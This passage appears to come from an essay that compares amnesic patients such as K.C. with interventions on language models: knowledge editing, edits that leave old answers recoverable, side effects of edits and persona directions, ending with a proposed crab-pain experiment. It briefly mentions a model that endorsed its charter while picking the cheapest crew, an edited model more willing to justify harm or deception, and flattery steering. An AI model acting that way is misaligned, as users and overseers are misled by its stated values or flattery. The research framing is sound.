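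For memory and values, the nearest thing to such a crossing comes from comparing K.C. with patients who have ventromedial damage. K.C. recalled no events but was normally willing to wait for money, while the ventromedial patients can recall single moments well but are less willing to wait. General damage to a single system is therefore unlikely to explain both results. But the results come from separate studies with different tests, so nobody has shown that the scores cross.

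Tests of values, unlike tests of memory, also lack correct answers. Someone who takes $50 today over $100 next year hasn't made an error in the way that someone who forgets his wedding has. Researchers can call a patient's choices impaired only if those choices differ from other people's or, better, from his own before the injury. Most studies of patients have no record of their choices before the injury.

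### What a double dissociation leaves open

Even a clear double dissociation does not show that two abilities are mostly separate. Nick Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines someone who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and someone else with the reverse problem. Nearly all of the machinery for digesting the two foods is the same. Recalling a friend's kindness and caring about kindness could overlap just as much. Both may depend on the concept of kindness, which most of these patients still had.

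A patient may also get the same result in a different way. In another of Chater's examples, a person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it, while a person with injured legs can write on a blackboard from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks. The injuries affect different tasks only because each injured part has a substitute in one task but not the other. K.C. may have had a substitute of this kind when he chose to wait for money. His choices show that people can value a later reward without picturing it, but not that healthy people do it that way.

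A damaged hippocampus may also still partly work. K.C. had lost most of both hippocampi, but the autopsy showed that three parts of the left one (CA2, CA4 and the dentate gyrus) had partly survived, as had some of the back of the right. The surviving tissue was not enough for him to recall events, but nobody knows whether it did anything else. Much more tissue may still have worked in the five men who refused to harm one person to save others, because their hippocampi had shrunk far less than K.C.'s.

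*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* tested the method by damaging the parts of a simple electrical system one after another. It argues that double dissociations typically do not reveal how such a system divides into parts. Davies accepts that a double dissociation proves nothing by itself, but points out that the same is true of all scientific evidence. A double dissociation can still make one explanation more likely than its rivals, as K.F.'s case did.

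### What four to twelve patients can show

Many studies of values in amnesia tested four to 12 patients, but a single patient can be enough to show that a value can survive the loss of event memory. This reasoning assumes, as Davies describes, that healthy minds have the same basic organisation and that an injury removes parts without adding new ones.

Small studies provide only weak evidence about how often values survive amnesia. Suppose amnesia changed the political views of one patient in four. A study of four patients would have a 32% chance of including nobody affected (0.75⁴), and a study of 12 would have a 3% chance (0.75¹²). Comparisons of averages are weak as well. With 12 patients and 12 healthy people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect, so they would probably miss a moderate change in values.

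Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues report that K.C. favoured the greater good unusually often in moral dilemmas, and explained each time that the good of the many outweighed the good of the few. The five men with smaller hippocampi tended to reject that choice. A study that averaged K.C. with them might have found nothing unusual. The difference may come from K.C.'s frontal damage, from how researchers worded the questions, or from what each man believed before he was hurt.

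Most of these patients kept their general knowledge, so their cases cannot show whether values depend on it. For example, a patient who votes for a candidate who shares his views on tax still knows what a tax is. His vote is evidence against the idea that political views depend on memory of events, but it does not show whether they rest on concepts, stored opinions or feelings.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

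A 2023 study of facts in language models showed that a successful edit is a poor guide to where the model stores a fact, even though researchers can choose exactly which weights to change.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could already recall. They used Meng and colleagues' tracing method to find which layers mattered most for recalling each fact, then used ROME to edit the fact at different layers. If edits work best where a fact is stored, they should have worked best at the layers that mattered most for recalling it.

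Edits were not more successful at the layers where tracing indicated that a fact was stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last. Tracing was hardly more useful when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

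Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. The best layer to edit may also depend on the editing method. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, trained a tiny model on invented facts, so they knew everything it had learned. Tracing identified the best layers to edit with ROME but not with fine-tuning.

### Edits that leave the old knowledge in place

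An edit can change a model's answer without replacing what the model knows. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that editing methods search for the easiest way to make a model produce a particular word, which may be a shortcut that ignores the meaning of the sentence. They edited a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", then added the word "not" to the prompt.

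In a test of nine editing methods on Llama 3 8B, the edited models gave the new answer for one set of facts 96% to 98% of the time when asked normally, and still gave it 67% to 77% of the time after "is not". For another set, they gave the new answer after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time, so the failure doesn't occur with every set of facts. Models may also handle "not" badly with facts they learned in ordinary training, and a comparison with unedited facts would show how much of the problem comes from editing.

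Liu and colleagues' true-or-false test is more informative. It asked edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B whether the new statements were true. On the first set of facts, the models answered yes only 27% to 37% of the time, although most of the editing methods had made them produce the new answer, such as "English", more than 80% of the time.

An edited model can also return to its old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question, and Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit returned to that answer in 73% of cases. They had selected facts prone to this, so the rate for all edits is probably lower. They traced the old answer to particular attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, in the model's later layers. The edit had left these heads unchanged, much as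 K.C.'s injury had left some of his hippocampal tissue intact.

Iofinova and Alistarh trained their model to forget a whole category of facts. A second category always matched the first, so a model that had truly lost one should have lost the other. After they retrained all the weights, the model answered questions about the first category incorrectly but still answered almost all of those about the second correctly. If the same is true of values, a model that has stopped expressing one may still act on it when someone asks a different question.

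### The same fact in several places

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the parts of a model needed to answer one kind of question about one fact. For example, a model can be asked to name a country's official language, pick it from a list, or judge whether a statement about it is true. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the parts tied to one kind of question reduced accuracy on that kind of question by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on other kinds of question about the same fact, and on the same kind of question about other facts, fell by at most 8%.

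All the questions concern a single fact, yet these results look like a series of double dissociations. A researcher who saw only the results might have concluded that the model had several unrelated pieces of knowledge.

The model could also partly compensate for the damage by reasoning before it answered. In tests of Gemma 2 9B on the locations of landmarks, switching off the relevant parts reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered immediately, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off parts tied to *other* kinds of question reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first, which suggests that it then retrieved the fact in several ways. Elhelo and colleagues do not claim that any of these sets of parts contains the whole fact.

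A value could be spread out in the same way. One set of weights might matter when a model describes its principles and another when it chooses a supplier. An edit could then change the description without changing the choice. The model that still endorsed its charter while picking the cheapest crew may be an example, although its developers had retrained it on choices rather than edited it.

### Side effects and control points

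Sometimes an intervention changes values it was not aimed at. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that made ten ROME edits to facts in Llama 3 8B and compared the edited model's answers with the original's. One language model proposed ways the answers differed, and another tried to use each description to tell which version had written new answers.

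On yes-or-no questions about personality, the edited model hardly differed from the original. In longer answers, it drifted into Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics and was more willing to justify harm or deception. The politics probably came from the edits, one of which involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. The differences were small. On the personality prompts, 41 of the 135 proposed descriptions of them passed the test, and on average they could be used to tell two answers apart about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

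The edits probably disturbed something that many answers depend on, rather than morals stored in the weights for Tirana. Pope and colleagues also examined a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, which is a partial test of whether deleting knowledge changes a model's character. None of the 135 descriptions passed on the personality prompts, although the model had become vaguer about facts.

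Persona directions call for similar caution. Suppose adding a flattery direction makes a model praise one user's poem for its rhythm and another user's business plan for its ambition. The researcher adds the same numbers both times, so the details of the praise must come from elsewhere in the model. The direction may control how much the model flatters without storing the content of the flattery, just as a radio's volume knob controls how loud the music is without storing the music.

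To test whether a direction stores a model's preference for flattery, researchers could remove that direction from the activations and ask the model to judge other people's flattery, or to reason before replying. If the model still favoured flattery, the direction had controlled only how the trait appeared in ordinary answers. Researchers could also train two models to flatter people about different things. A direction that stored what each model valued should differ between them, while one that only controlled whether they flattered could be the same in both.

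The ventromedial prefrontal cortex may be a control point as well, since damage there makes people's preferences less steady without erasing them.

### Where the comparison between patients and models fails

Editing a fact is more like giving someone a false belief, as Hase and colleagues describe it, than like causing amnesia. The edit supplies a new answer that the model may use in later reasoning, rather than only taking a memory away. The comparison is still loose, because edited models often miss consequences that a person with the same false belief would notice.

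Clearing a model's context or deleting its saved notes is more like losing memory of events, although the model keeps nothing from the deleted conversation, not even a feeling. Its character survives because training already set it, so we can learn little from its survival about how that character formed.

Models also have no known counterpart to the brain's evaluation circuits. Hunger, pain and pleasure affect a baby long before she has a concept of fairness, and they depend on circuits that evolved, not on anything she learns from language. Training gives a language model both its knowledge and its preferences by adjusting the same weights. A program scores the model's answers during training, but it is usually separate from the model and plays no part once the model is in use. Researchers may yet find a part of a model that works like an evaluation circuit, but until they do, they cannot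 use E.V.R.'s case to predict the effects of damaging a model.

None of this affects the logic of intervention. In both brains and language models, if changing one thing while holding everything else fixed changes a choice, then the choice depends on that thing. The cautions also apply to both, as Chater's allergies and the electrical system suggest. But researchers can't carry findings from one to the other, so K.C.'s patience is not evidence that a model would stay patient without its notes.

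### An experiment that could separate the views

Most studies have changed either a model's factual knowledge or its behavior, and have measured different outcomes. A better experiment would make both kinds of change in copies of one model and give every copy the same tests before and after.

Suppose the subject is whether crabs feel pain. Researchers could train one copy of a model on questions and answers about experiments in which crabs guard their wounds and give up food to avoid shocks, with no mention of what anyone ought to do. They could train a second copy on conversations in which an assistant discourages cooks from boiling live crabs, without giving a reason. They could train a third on questions and answers saying that crabs show no such reactions, and a fourth on conversations in which the assistant recommends boiling crabs alive, again without giving a reason. They could train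 a fifth on the same amount of text about where crabs live, to show which effects come from training on any text about crabs.

The two main changes should also be equally strong. Researchers could continue each kind of training until the model advised against boiling live crabs in, say, 80% of ordinary recipe requests. Then they would measure:

- beliefs, by having the model mark biology exams and predict the results of new experiments
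- self-description, by asking how much it cares about animals and how it would act
- choices, by giving it work in which kinder options cost more, some involving crabs, some involving other animals and some involving neither

Varying the cost would show how much weight the model gave to an animal's pain, as varying the chance of rain does for someone who dislikes getting wet. The questions should come in several forms, with and without time to reason, in case a change affects only one route to an answer. Researchers should also repeat the training several times. The two views of models predict different results:

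| Measurement | If character is a separate component | If goals follow from beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Choices about other animals, after learning facts about crabs | Little change | Change, if the model draws wider conclusions from the facts |
| Self-description, after learning facts about crabs | Little change | Changes along with the choices |
| Beliefs about crabs, after training in conduct | Little change | May change to fit the conduct |
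| Choices about crabs, after the model hears that the experiments were faked | The copy that learned facts goes back to its old choices; the copy trained in conduct does not | Both go back as far as their choices rest on the belief |

The most informative result would be a crossing like Ann and Bob's, in which the copy that learned facts changed its beliefs more and the copy trained in conduct changed its choices about other animals more. The strength of the training could not explain both differences. If the copy that learned facts changed more on every measure, its training might have been stronger, despite the matching. Either result would show what the model's choices depend on, but not which weights hold its values. To find those weights, researchers would need to remove and restore parts of the model and check for other routes to the same choices.

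A human version could randomly assign volunteers either to learn the facts or to practise cooking without live crabs, and could include people with anterograde amnesia. If those people later avoided boiling crabs but no longer knew about the experiments, a feeling or a habit would explain this better than a belief.
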